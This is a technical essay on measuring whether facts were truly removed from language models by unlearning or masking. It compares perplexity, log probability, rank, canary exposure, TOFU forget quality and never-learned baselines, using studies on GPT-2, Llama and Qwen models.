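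The group also tested whether the effect depended on the exact combination of remaining weights. They switched off more weights at random, in steps of 0.5%, and small further removals did not significantly restore the target facts. This makes it less likely that the mask had worked by accident, but it does not show that the information was gone.

### Random damage that looks targeted

The random masks show that perplexity differences can mislead even when no two methods are being compared. On WordNet, removing random weights raised perplexity by 24.3 on the target facts, from 162.4, and by 14.6 on the control facts, from 73.2. The increase was larger for the target facts, but in proportion to the starting values it was slightly larger for the control facts. In log probability, the target facts lost about 0.1 nats and the control facts about 0.2. ConceptNet shows the same pattern.

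This matters when an experimenter subtracts the control result from the target result to isolate the specific loss. Here there was no specific loss, but the difference is positive when measured in perplexity rather than in nats.

Bayazit and colleagues used a different mask to search for a small group of weights that could express the target facts without the rest, rather than for weights whose removal suppresses those facts. Switching that group off raised perplexity by an average of 154.0 on the target facts and 83.5 on the control facts. Given the usual starting perplexities on WordNet, both sets of facts had lost roughly half their probability, so the gap between the two increases is again misleading. They concluded that those weights may help express relational facts in general.

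### Two removal methods and two winners

On WordNet, switching off neurons looks more effective than switching off weights when measured by perplexity difference (715.9 against 590.9), but less effective when measured by rank change (288.7 against 320.9).

Log probability can help here, although the group reports it only for the weight masks. The perplexities of the seven sets imply an average loss of about 1.6 nats for the neuron masks and 1.2 for the weight masks. Both estimates are probably slightly high because they are calculated from perplexities averaged over seeds, but they put the two kinds of mask in the same order as the perplexity difference does.

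The methods' order by mean rank change may depend on a single set. Under weight masking, the facts around "magnitude" fell by 1,368.7 places on average, 61% of the total across the seven sets. Without that set, the mean rank change is 146 instead of 320.9. "Magnitude" is also one of two sets on which weight masking raised perplexity more than neuron masking did. It is the most likely cause of the reversal, but the group does not give the neuron masks' rank changes for each set, which would be needed to confirm this.

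The control facts matter more than either score for choosing between the methods. Neuron masking raised their perplexity from 73.2 to about 95.4, a loss of 0.27 nats, while weight masking left it almost unchanged. If the target facts suffered the same general loss as the control facts, neuron masking removed about 1.3 nats specific to the target facts and weight masking about 1.2. These amounts are similar, so the difference in damage to the control facts favours weight masking. Bayazit and colleagues also prefer weight masking, because the learned neuron masks damaged the WordNet control facts even more than random neuron masks did.

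### Ten sets of facts compared

The results for single sets show larger disagreements than the averages do. These are the weight-masking results on GPT-2 small, ordered by starting perplexity.

| Target set | Starting perplexity | Perplexity difference | Rank change | Nats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 51.9 | 62.3 | 83.7 | 0.7 |
| communication | 96.3 | 104.8 | 117.0 | 0.7 |
| change | 109.7 | 567.2 | 139.1 | 1.4 |
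| statement | 170.2 | 152.5 | 154.5 | 0.6 |
| location | 198.0 | 810.5 | 344.9 | 1.6 |
| representation | 210.7 | 221.8 | 38.1 | 0.7 |
| magnitude | 299.9 | 2,216.9 | 1,368.7 | 2.1 |
| fruit | 381.6 | 743.9 | 1,164.9 | 1.0 |
| sun | 387.5 | 888.4 | 331.7 | 1.2 |
| swimming | 517.8 | 276.8 | 411.6 | 0.4 |

Log probability fell by 0.7 nats on each of the building, communication and representation sets, which roughly halves a token's probability and doubles perplexity. Perplexity should therefore rise by about 53, 98 and 214, close to the reported 62.3, 104.8 and 221.8. Rounding could explain the gaps for communication and representation, since the unrounded loss could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75 nats. For building, even a loss of 0.75 nats would raise perplexity by only 58. The rest of that gap comes from averaging over seeds, whose losses on the building set ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 nats.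 Perplexity grows exponentially as log probability falls, so the seed with the largest loss raises the average more than the seed with the smallest loss lowers it.

Starting perplexity does not explain the rank changes. The representation set started with the highest perplexity of the three, yet its gold tokens fell by the fewest places. One possible reason for the mismatch is that each average covers only about a dozen facts, so a single fact that fell about 900 places would account for the building set's whole average. Another is that the training loss favors a flatter output, which lowers the gold token's probability without necessarily changing its rank. The published averages cannot separate these explanations, but the ranks of individual facts before and after the removal would.

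The swimming set is the most puzzling, because it lost the fewest nats of all ten sets but had the third-largest rank change. Its high starting perplexity suggests that many of its gold tokens began far down the list, where a small change in logit can move a token past hundreds of others. Judged by rank change alone, this would look like one of the more thorough removals, even though the gold tokens kept about two thirds of their probability.

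The larger models are a similar case. For the communication, location and representation sets, perplexity rose by an average of 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL. The increase in GPT-2 large is about eleven times that in GPT-2 XL, but the estimated losses in log probability are about 3.7 and 2.0 nats. It is unclear why GPT-2 large still lost much more, since the increases do not rise or fall steadily with model size. Each figure comes from only two seeds.

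### Whether the model knew the facts

A removal experiment assumes that the model had the fact to begin with. Before the removal, the mean rank of the gold token in GPT-2 small was 45.4 on the WordNet target sets and 290.6 on the ConceptNet ones, so the correct answer was, on average, far from the model's first choice.

The mean rank alone could be misleading, because thirteen facts at rank 1 and one at rank 600 would average about 44, even though the model would know nearly all of them. The starting perplexities make such a case unlikely. In the magnitude set, perplexity began at 299.9. If half the gold tokens had a probability of 0.50, and hence a perplexity of 2, the other half would need a typical perplexity of 299.9²/2, or about 45,000, which is almost as high as a uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give. It is much more plausible that the model was confident about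 fewer than half of the facts.

The magnitude set also had the largest change of the ten sets on all three scores. So removal appeared to work best on a set where GPT-2 small had given the gold tokens a typical probability of about 0.3%, the lowest among the WordNet sets.

Some of the prompts, however, are vague. "A region is a" can continue with "place" as easily as with the gold token "location". Others are awkward English, such as "A wine comprises of a fruit". Bayazit and colleagues tried several templates for each fact and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, because they wanted facts the model was already confident about. This should have helped, but the remaining uncertainty may come from the prompts as much as from the model.

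If the model did not know a fact before the removal, a fall in the gold token's rank from 300 to 700 is not a loss of knowledge. If it knew the fact but the prompt was vague, the fall may reflect a change in how the model continues vague sentences. The simplest remedy would be to report separately the facts whose gold token ranked first before the removal, or at least first among plausible nouns. Bayazit and colleagues also trained the masked model further on commonsense questions, which provides some evidence of another kind but does not show which of these single facts the model knew at the start.

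### A perplexity above 30,000

The neuron masks produced the largest figures in the experiment. On the fruit set, perplexity rose by 31,617, from 381.6 to about 32,000. A uniform output would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The log probability of the gold tokens fell by about 4.4 nats, to about 0.45 nats above the uniform level.

A perplexity of 32,000 is high but still below V, the perplexity of a uniform distribution, so the average gives no evidence that the mask pushed the gold tokens in particular below chance. The training loss pushes every token's probability towards 1/V, and this perplexity is what one would expect if the probabilities had nearly reached that target. Some gold tokens could still be below chance while others are well above it, because the perplexity is an average.

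A model that had never learned the fact would still favour plausible words after "A fruit can be". The mask therefore seems to have removed much more than the fact, at least for these prompts.

Across the three ConceptNet sets, neuron masking moved the gold tokens down by 8,720 places on average, to a mean rank of about 9,000. A random order would give a mean rank of about 25,000. The gold tokens' mean rank was thus still within the top fifth of the vocabulary, even though their probabilities had fallen close to the uniform level. Some trace of the facts may have survived in the order of the tokens. Equally, the gold tokens may be common words, which the model still ranked above rare word fragments. Comparing each gold token with wrong answers of similar frequency would help to decide between these explanations.

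The results on the control facts do not suggest a general collapse. Perplexity on these facts rose by 71.9 from 172.3 (about 0.35 nats), almost exactly as much as with random neuron masks. The near-uniform output was therefore largely confined to the target prompts. This matches the training objective, but it does not show whether the mask acted on the facts or on the wording of the prompts.

### Twenty other wordings

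Bayazit and colleagues checked whether the effect extended to 20 phrasings that had not been used to train the mask. They used the communication, location and representation sets from WordNet, so the test does not cover the near-uniform results on ConceptNet.

| Target set | Weight masks: original wording | Weight masks: other wordings | Neuron masks: original wording | Neuron masks: other wordings |
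|---|---|---|---|---|
| communication | 104.8 | 492.4 | 109.2 | 866.8 |
| location | 810.5 | 684.9 | 425.3 | 941.6 |
| representation | 221.8 | 916.4 | 653.6 | 1,928.9 |

The entries are perplexity differences on the target facts. The group says the conclusions for weight masking do not change with other prompt styles. The removal even looks stronger on most of the unseen wordings when judged by perplexity difference.

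The starting perplexities suggest that the suppression carried over only weakly to the other wordings. Perplexity on the target facts started at an average of 3,231 for those wordings, compared with 96 to 211 for the training wordings. For the communication set, a rise of 492.4 from 3,231 is only 15%, or 0.14 nats, while the set lost 0.7 nats on the training wordings. The same calculation gives about 0.19 nats for location, which lost 1.6 on the training wordings, and 0.25 for representation, which lost 0.7. The calculation is rough, because 3,231 is a single average for the target facts and a few very poor wordings may have raised it considerably, but the gap is wide.

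A more charitable reading is that the model, with a perplexity of 3,231, hardly expressed the facts in these wordings to begin with, so there was little to suppress. That would make the test uninformative, not successful. A stronger version would keep only the alternative wordings that the original model completed well.

The two methods again differ in their effect on the control facts. Under weight masking, the control facts' perplexity on the other wordings barely changed, moving by between −33.0 and 3.0 from a starting average of 2,368. Under neuron masking, it fell by 325.0 for the communication mask and rose by 284.5 and 654.5 for the other two. These changes of up to 28% support the group's view that neuron masking does not reliably leave other facts unaffected.

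### Scoring accuracy instead

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by counting correct answers, but their method had some new ones. They studied two sizes of Meta's Llama-2 model on 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's occupation. For each relation, they looked for the neurons whose activity best distinguished prompts about it from prompts about other relations. They then set the outputs of the top 3,000 neurons to zero (the smaller model has about 836,000 feed-forward neurons) and tested the model on 50 facts that they had not used in the search. They counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens matched the right answer.

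Zeroing the neurons the group had found lowered accuracy notably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The size of the effect varied greatly between relations. In the smaller model, zeroing just 50 neurons lowered accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of the questions on people's occupations correctly with 50,000 neurons zeroed. Testing in other languages is more demanding than using a new English template, and accuracy fell in nearly all of the languages tested, even though the group had found the neurons with English prompts only.

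Accuracy has a clear advantage over perplexity difference when the original model did not know some of the facts. The original model got some of the 50 test facts wrong. Those facts were already counted as wrong, so they add nothing to the measured drop in accuracy, but they can account for most of the difference in perplexity. Accuracy also directly measures what share of the facts the model could produce before the removal.

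However, accuracy measures output under only one prompt and one decoding rule. If the removal makes the model begin with "The CEO is" instead of the name, Liu and colleagues count the fact as lost. Log probability would also fall in that case, but the change in phrasing could be identified from the name's rank and the new first token.

Accuracy also hides partial losses, and one of the group's tests suggests how common these may be. They took the 103 questions that the smaller Llama-2 model still answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of them. It answered the other 78 correctly with either set of neurons switched off, but not with both. Each set alone had probably already reduced the correct answer's lead, and the answer's log probability would have shown whether this had happened.

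## What score a model without the fact would give

When Bayazit and colleagues switched off weights in GPT-2 small, the perplexity of the "building" facts rose from 51.9 to about 114. Judging how much the model lost requires the perplexity those facts would have in a model without them, which they did not measure. The removal was about right if that perplexity is 110, had barely begun if it is 5,000, and went too far if it is 60. One way to find it is to compare the correct answer with other answers that would be equally probable in a model without the facts. Another is to train such a model and measure its perplexity.

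### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

The first approach comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied whether language models memorise rare strings in their training text, such as social security numbers. They chose not to report the string's perplexity, because it depends heavily on the model and the data. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training text.

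They planted a secret of their own instead. They drew nine digits at random, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, and trained a model on the result. Any other nine-digit number could equally have been the secret, so a model that had not memorised it would have no reason to prefer it. They then scored all 10^9 versions of the sentence and sorted them from most to least probable. The exposure of the secret is

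exposure = log2(N) − log2(r), where N is the number of candidates and r is the secret's rank among them.

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log2(10^9) − log2(1) ≈ 29.9, the highest possible value. Exposure rises by one each time the rank halves, so it would have been 19.9 at rank 1,000 and 1 halfway down the list.

The planted sentence scored 14.63 bits, a probability of about 1 in 25,000. That number is hard to interpret alone but informative when compared with the runner-up, which differed from the secret in one digit and was about 15 times less probable. Greedy decoding would have missed the secret, because the model's most probable first digit was 0 and the secret begins with 2.

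Scoring a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so the group also fitted a smooth curve to the candidates' scores and used it to estimate what share of them would score better than the secret. The negative log2 of that share can exceed log2(N), so it can show how far the secret is ahead of the other candidates, which an exact rank of 1 does not.

### The exposure of a secret the model does not know

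One might expect a model that knows nothing to give an exposure of zero, but zero is the score of the candidate in last place. For an ignorant model, the secret is equally likely to have any rank. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, averages the formula over all possible ranks and gets

log2(N) − (1/N) Σ log2(i) ≈ 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, where i runs over the ranks from 1 to N (for large N).

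The median exposure of unmemorised secrets is 1. Jagielski prefers the median to the mean, which a few secrets that score high by chance can pull up. A quarter of unmemorised secrets have an exposure above 2, and one in eight has an exposure above 3.

A successful removal should therefore lower exposure to about these values and no further. If twenty secrets all had exposures near zero, the model would be ranking every true secret at or near the bottom, which it could hardly do unless it retained some information about which answer was true. Rank as a percentage of N would show this more clearly than exposure, because the whole lower half of the ranking has exposures between 0 and 1.

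Exposure can detect knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on e-mails that each contained a four-digit code, then ranked the true code among all 10,000 possibilities, which makes the highest possible exposure 13.29. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, codes that had appeared eight times in training reached a median exposure of 4, equivalent to a rank of about 625. Greedy decoding is very unlikely to produce a code when more than 600 others are likelier, but an unknown code would typically rank near 5,000. The group uses the ranking to capture slight increases in memorisation that do not show in the generated text. After 16 appearances, exposure reached its maximum and greedy decoding often produced the code.

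In other runs, the input showed the code during training, so the model could learn to copy it. When the test hid the code, the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed below 1.2 even after the code had appeared 64 times in training, which is about what Jagielski's calculation gives for an unmemorised secret. A fact can evidently appear in training dozens of times without the model learning it in a form that a later test can detect, so an experimenter should compare the model's score with the score expected from a model without the fact, both before and after the removal.

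### Smaller sets of candidates

Most facts do not come with a billion equally likely alternatives, so researchers pick a few rivals. Research on model editing often compares just two answers, the old one and the new one that the edit is meant to install, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022. The edit succeeds on a fact if

ln p(new) − ln p(old) > 0,

and the score is the share of facts for which this holds. It amounts to a ranking with two candidates, so the old answer's exposure can only be 1 or 0.

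This comparison is a lenient test of removal. An edit that leaves "Paris" at 0.40 and raises "Rome" to 0.41 passes, although sampling would still produce "Paris" 40% of the time. If the aim is to remove facts without replacing them, the tester can compare each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same kind. If the two answers are equally plausible, a model without the facts should give a higher probability to the correct one about half the time. A model that gives a higher probability to the wrong answer on every fact doesn't match a model without the facts, because guessing would almost never produce that result over many facts.

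The truth ratio in TOFU uses several wrong answers. As *TULIP* (2026) summarises it, the benchmark has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each invented author. For a question q with k wrong answers w(1), …, w(k) and a paraphrased correct answer c,

truth ratio = [(1/k) Σ P(w(i)|q)^(1/|w(i)|)] / P(c|q)^(1/|c|),

where |c| is the number of tokens in c. A value below 1 means that the model favours the correct answer, and a value above 1 means that it favours the wrong ones.

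Refusals distort the truth ratio less than they distort perplexity. When a refusal makes every other reply a hundred times less probable, the ratio's numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor if the answers have the same length. The ratio doesn't change, and it shouldn't, because the correct answer is still as probable relative to the wrong ones as it was before.

A model without the fact may not have a truth ratio of 1, because the wrong answers may be more or less natural sentences than the correct one. The score also depends on the formula. For TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, *Replay What Matters* divides the correct answer's length-normalised probability by the sum of the length-normalised probabilities of four wrong answers. If all five probabilities are equal, the score is 0.25. It would be 0.20 if the sum also included the correct answer.

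On some multiple-choice questions, a model without the facts could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. *TULIP* uses 25% as the reference score for WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and counts accuracy closer to it as more effective unlearning. But *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can often reason its way to the answer of a multiple-choice question. One of the paper's questions asks how an author's father influenced her works on leadership. Someone who had never heard of the author would probably choose "It provides practical examples of leadership" over "It has no influence on her works".

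### How the candidates change the verdict

Suppose that after a removal, a model completing "Mozart was born in" gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.30, "Prague" 0.05, the gold token "Salzburg" 0.04, and every other place less than 0.04 (treating each name as one token).

| Candidates | Rank of "Salzburg" | Exposure | Highest possible exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg, Vienna | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
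| Salzburg, Graz, Linz, Innsbruck | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 European towns | 3 of 10,000 | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The first comparison suggests that the fact is gone, while the other two suggest that the model still has nearly all of it. None of the three is conclusive. Any model that associates Mozart with Austria is likely to give Vienna a high score. Even a model that had never learned where he was born would rank Salzburg above thousands of small towns, because texts about music mention Salzburg so often.

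Carlini and colleagues avoided this difficulty by drawing the secret at random, so all candidates were equally likely in advance. For a natural fact, the candidates would have to be equally likely under a model that lacks the fact, which is hard to check without such a model.

Even when secrets are random, exposure depends on how many candidates the true secret is ranked against. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested models that read screenshots, using codes with 2^43 possible values. They ranked each true code against 19,999 other sampled codes, so a code that ranked first had an exposure of 14.3, instead of the 43 it would have had for ranking first among all possible codes.

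The order of the answer options can also change a model's answers. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned models that read both images and text. Of the target questions that these models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in all the other orders tested, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the target data. The 6% is needed to interpret the 25%, because even a model that never learned the facts gets some of its wrong answers right when the options are reordered.

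### Training a model that never learned the facts

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) directly measured the score a model gets without the fact. The experiment used 156 invented people, each born in one of twelve cities with single-token names. The facts about 48 of them formed the target set, and the model was meant to retain the facts about another 60. The remaining 48 people served as controls, and no model learned anything about them.

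Kaleem trained models from GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base in a way that made it certain which facts each one contained. One model learned the facts about the target people and the 60 others. The never-learned models started from the same base model and trained for the same number of passes through the data, but without the target facts. The suppressed models learned all the facts and then went through unlearning that could change only their upper layers. Their lower layers compute exactly what they did before unlearning, so the facts remain encoded there, whatever the model outputs.

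Kaleem also tried three ordinary unlearning methods on these models: negative preference optimisation (NPO); gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the target facts with normal training on the rest; and representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations on target facts in a random direction. For a fair comparison, Kaleem used the first checkpoint at which each model answered at most 15% of the target questions correctly, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the 60 others, and had at most 20% higher perplexity on ordinary sentences. Gradient difference never met these conditions, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2, but most of its Qwen3 runs needed a looser limit on perplexity.

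The never-learned models gave the correct city an average log probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. These values would have been hard to predict. An even guess among the twelve cities gives −2.5 nats, and a uniform output over GPT-2's vocabulary gives −10.8. The never-learned models had trained on 60 other people until they knew nearly all of them, so they probably made confident wrong guesses about people they had never encountered, which would make the correct city very improbable.

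Every unlearned or suppressed model scored even lower than the never-learned model. On GPT-2, the two suppressed models averaged −46 and −28 nats, and the two NPO models averaged −33 and −36. On Qwen3, the suppressed models averaged about −70. The table shows how many nats each model fell below the never-learned one, and splits that gap into the drop that also affected the control people and the extra drop on the target people. Small mismatches come from rounding.

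| Model | Drop on control people | Extra drop on target people | Total drop on target people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, suppressed, only the last layer changed | 14.1 | 22.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-2, suppressed, last three layers changed | 10.0 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 | 23.7–26.5 |
| Qwen3, suppressed, only the last layer changed (two runs) | 20.6–21.4 | 38.8–39.4 | 59.4–60.8 |
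| Qwen3, suppressed, last seven layers changed | 13.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 | 23.2–46.1 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

General damage to the model accounted for a large part of most of these drops. Under NPO on GPT-2, the log probability of the true city fell by about 16 nats even for people no model had learned about. The extra drop for the target people was still clearly different from zero for every model. The control people are needed because comparing only with the never-learned model would count the general damage as an effect on the target facts.

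### Why a score below ignorance points to suppression

Ignorance alone should not push perplexity above the vocabulary size, but models that never learned the target facts give a more realistic baseline. If a model scores far worse than that baseline on the target facts, and the gap is much smaller on the controls, something in the model must still distinguish the target facts from the rest, so the poor score is a trace of their former presence.

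This makes "higher perplexity is better" a faulty rule. In Kaleem's experiment, it ranks the suppressed GPT-2 model first, at −46 nats (a perplexity of about 10^20), even though that model's lower layers still encode the facts by construction. The never-learned model, with a perplexity of about 8,000, comes last, although it is the only one that certainly lacks the facts. A better rule would favor scores close to the never-learned model's and count a much higher perplexity as a failure.

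Other work has found the same overshoot. *FaLW* (2026) reports that models unlearned with the SalUn method gave the forgotten data consistently lower probabilities than retrained models, even though the method also used the data to be kept. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, define good unlearning as a return to the retrained model's output distribution rather than suppression of the answer. Kaleem cites a smaller gap from their experiments, in which models that matched the reference on a trained probe still scored about 2.8 nats below the never-learned level on facts held out from the test.

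A model with a low average may have made only the true city improbable, or it may have made all twelve cities improbable after a target person's name. In the second case, the output would reveal who was in the target set but not where they were born. The GPT-2 models at −46 and −28 nats each still answered 14.6% of the target questions correctly, slightly more than guessing among twelve cities would give, so they cannot have ranked the true city last for everyone. Ranking the true city against the other eleven for each person would show how often each kind of suppression occurred, so it helps to do this in both the unlearned model and the model that never learned the fact.

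A score that matches that of a model without the fact does not prove removal either, since a procedure could lower the answer's score by just the right amount. Yang and Yeung built an attack that suppressed the answer by a fixed amount, and it defeated their set of output-based tests in a quarter of the cases. Kaleem's internal tests also gave conflicting results. Probes could find no more about the target facts in the NPO models than in the never-learned model. But after further training on half of the target facts, the NPO models did much better on the other half than the never-learned model did. In this case, the log probability, which was far below the reference, was a more accurate sign than the probes of whether the facts had been removed.

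The main weakness of this evidence is its scale. Kaleem used two small models, 48 one-token facts and only one kind of suppressed model. The score also varied somewhat between never-learned models trained with different seeds, especially on Qwen3. That variation is unlikely to explain differences of 20 to 60 nats, but we can be less sure about the 7.8 nats for RMU.

### TOFU's forget quality

Forget quality compares whole distributions instead of averages. The tester computes the truth ratio of every target question in the unlearned model and in a model trained only on the data to be kept. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.8 but only 40% of the other model's do, D is at least 0.3.

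Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

p ≈ 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of target questions.

With 40 questions and D = 0.3, the p-value is about 0.055. The same D gives a much smaller p-value with more questions. Papers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0, and a score below −1.3 means p < 0.05.

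In principle, forget quality penalises overshoot, because a model that suppresses the correct answers too far will have larger truth ratios than the never-learned model. This is an advantage over simply requiring higher perplexity. However, forget quality cannot detect an overshoot that lowers the probabilities of correct and wrong answers by the same factor, because the ratio does not change.

Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose history they knew. As they expected, the p-value was low when they compared a never-learned model with one trained on all the data, and high when they compared the never-learned model with one that had never seen TOFU. It was also high for a random model. A model that knows nothing can therefore score well on forget quality. TOFU includes a separate score to catch this, called model utility, which combines nine measurements on data that the model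 should still handle well.

A test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when two models differ, so a high p-value does not show that they are alike.

### Which wording and which tokens to score

The truth ratio uses a paraphrase of the correct answer, and *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* shows that this choice can greatly change the score. When the group used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality measured with the paraphrased answers improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which still fails the test but looks like considerable progress. With the original answers, which the group had used for the unlearning, the score was −31.05. The unlearned model also still reproduced original answers word for word, including the statement that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

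The exact figures are puzzling because one percent of TOFU is 40 questions, and with 40 values from each model, the test cannot give a p-value below about 10^−23. The group may have scored more than 40 values per model. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figures, though, because the copied answers show the failure directly.

Their alternative avoids fixed answers. It samples 100 answers per question from each model and measures how differently the two models score them:

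FADE = E_r[ln p_r(x) − ln p_u(x)] + E_u[ln p_u(x) − ln p_r(x)],

where p_r is the never-learned model, p_u is the unlearned one, and E_r and E_u are averages over answers x that each model generates. The result is near zero only if the models behave alike on their own typical answers. By this measure, many unlearning methods ended up further from the never-learned model than they had been before unlearning started, even as their scores on the usual metrics improved. FADE covers a model's whole behaviour on a question, however, so it can rise because the model has become worse at writing sentences and not because it has kept the fact.

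A more targeted option is to score only the informative tokens in the reference answer, as *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* does. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model assigned those tokens the following average probabilities.

| Model | 10% of TOFU removed | 5% removed | 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Retrained without the target facts | 0.415 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
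| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| TNPO, a token-weighted relative of NPO | 0.595 | 0.517 | 0.971 |
| The group's own method | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.418 |

Gradient ascent lowered the probability too little on the largest target set and too much on the two smaller ones. Ranking methods by lowest probability would place gradient ascent above the group's own method on those two sets, although the group's method came much closer to the retrained model.

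The TNPO result for the smallest set suggests that a model can score well on forget quality while still giving the facts almost all the probability. The probability of the informative tokens rose from 0.953 before unlearning to 0.971 after. Yet in the group's main results for the same model and target set, TNPO had a forget quality of about −0.12, or p ≈ 0.77, so by the usual threshold the test could not distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. The set has only 40 questions, which is probably part of the reason.

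### When no retrained model is available

The obvious objection is that retraining is expensive, which is why people use unlearning methods. Miao and colleagues add that a developer who had a retrained model could deploy it and would not need unlearning.

The proposed metric, DCUE, replaces the retrained model with the original open model that the developer started from. It applies when the target facts were added through fine-tuning, since the original model was not trained on them. Another language model first picks out the core tokens of each answer, the few words that decide whether it is right. DCUE then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give those tokens.

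Some of this gap comes from fine-tuning on the data that the developer wants to keep. To estimate that part, DCUE measures the same gap on a validation set of similar facts that the model did not train on. The corrected gap is

S = S(target) − min{S(validation), S(target)}.

If the gap is 0.35 on the target facts and 0.20 on the validation facts, the corrected gap is 0.15. DCUE converts the corrected gap into a p-value, where a higher value means better unlearning. By this measure, six common unlearning methods achieved very little. On Llama-2-7B with a 10% target set, the p-value was about 10^−33 before unlearning, at most about 10^−30 after any of the six methods, and 1 for a retrained model.

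The correction ignores the direction of the gaps, so DCUE could miss suppression. For example, fine-tuning might teach the model the answer format and so raise the probabilities of the validation answers, giving a gap of 0.20. If unlearning then pushed the probabilities of the target answers below the original model's, also with a gap of 0.20, the corrected gap would be zero and the score perfect. Miao and colleagues checked the correction on a fully fine-tuned model and a fully retrained one, where it nearly always agreed with a direct comparison. The check does not cover this case because neither model had its answers suppressed.

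The objection about cost is strongest for a company that wants to verify one deletion in one large model. It is weaker for researchers testing methods, who can fine-tune a model on invented facts and train the reference the same way with some of those facts left out. Kaleem trained the GPT-2 models on an ordinary processor and the Qwen3 models on a single graphics card. Results from such tests may not carry over to large models or to facts learned in original training, but they can show that a method fails even in an easy case.

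Some comparisons need no second model. Exposure compares a planted secret with others from the same random source that never entered the training data, and the control people in Kaleem's experiment allow a similar comparison within the unlearned model. For a real fact, one could ask the model the same question about invented people or places and measure the probability it assigns to the same answer. This gives only a rough estimate of the score without the fact, because a real name has associations that an invented one lacks.

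Yang and Yeung tried to certify unlearning without a retrained model. The first version of their procedure used an absolute standard that the retrained reference itself failed in most cases. After they adjusted the standard for general damage, the procedure certified a model in about a third of the cases and gave no decision in the rest. The certified models differed from the retrained reference by no more than retrained models differ from one another.

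## Tests of the metrics on models whose knowledge is known

Researchers can use models that never learned a set of facts to test a metric, as well as to check whether a removal worked. They train some models with the facts and others without them, so they know beforehand which models should score higher. They can then measure how reliably the metric separates the two groups.

### Thirty models with the facts and thirty without

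Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, graded 12 metrics on 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 30 trained with the target facts and 30 without them. The facts came from the largest of TOFU's target sets, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors.

The training data varied between models so that a metric could not score well just by detecting that a model had been trained on the question format. Some models learned the facts from the original answers, some from reworded answers, and some from long biographies of the authors in TOFU. Of the models without the facts, some trained only on the rest of TOFU, while others also trained on the target questions with wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities.

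The group calls the first grade faithfulness and defines it as the area under the ROC curve. For every possible cutoff, this curve plots the share of models with the facts that score above the cutoff against the same share for models without the facts. The area equals the fraction of all pairs of one model with the facts and one without in which the model with the facts scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

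Suppose three models with the facts score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and three without them score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Pairing each model that has the facts with each that lacks them gives nine pairs. Only 0.40 and 0.50 are in the wrong order, so the area under the ROC curve is 8/9, or 0.89. A metric that gave every model the same score would have an area of 0.5. Gekhman and colleagues used the same calculation to compare right and wrong answers within a single model.

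The area depends only on how a metric orders the models, so it cannot show whether perplexity or log probability is the better measure. If a tester computes both from the same average loss for each model, the two metrics order the models identically and get the same faithfulness. They can differ only if the tester converts each fact's score before averaging.

The area also doesn't measure whether a metric can distinguish suppressed facts from missing ones, because neither pool contains a model that learned the facts and then went through unlearning. A metric could separate the pools perfectly and still classify a suppressed fact as missing.

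### Exact memorisation and extraction strength

Two of the metrics depend on which tokens the model ranks first. Exact memorisation is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model ranks first when the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the evaluator must supply before greedy decoding completes it word for word:

extraction strength = 1 − k/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough.

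Greedy decoding completes the answer correctly only if every remaining token ranks first. Extraction strength is therefore the share of the answer after the last token not ranked first, and it cannot exceed exact memorisation.

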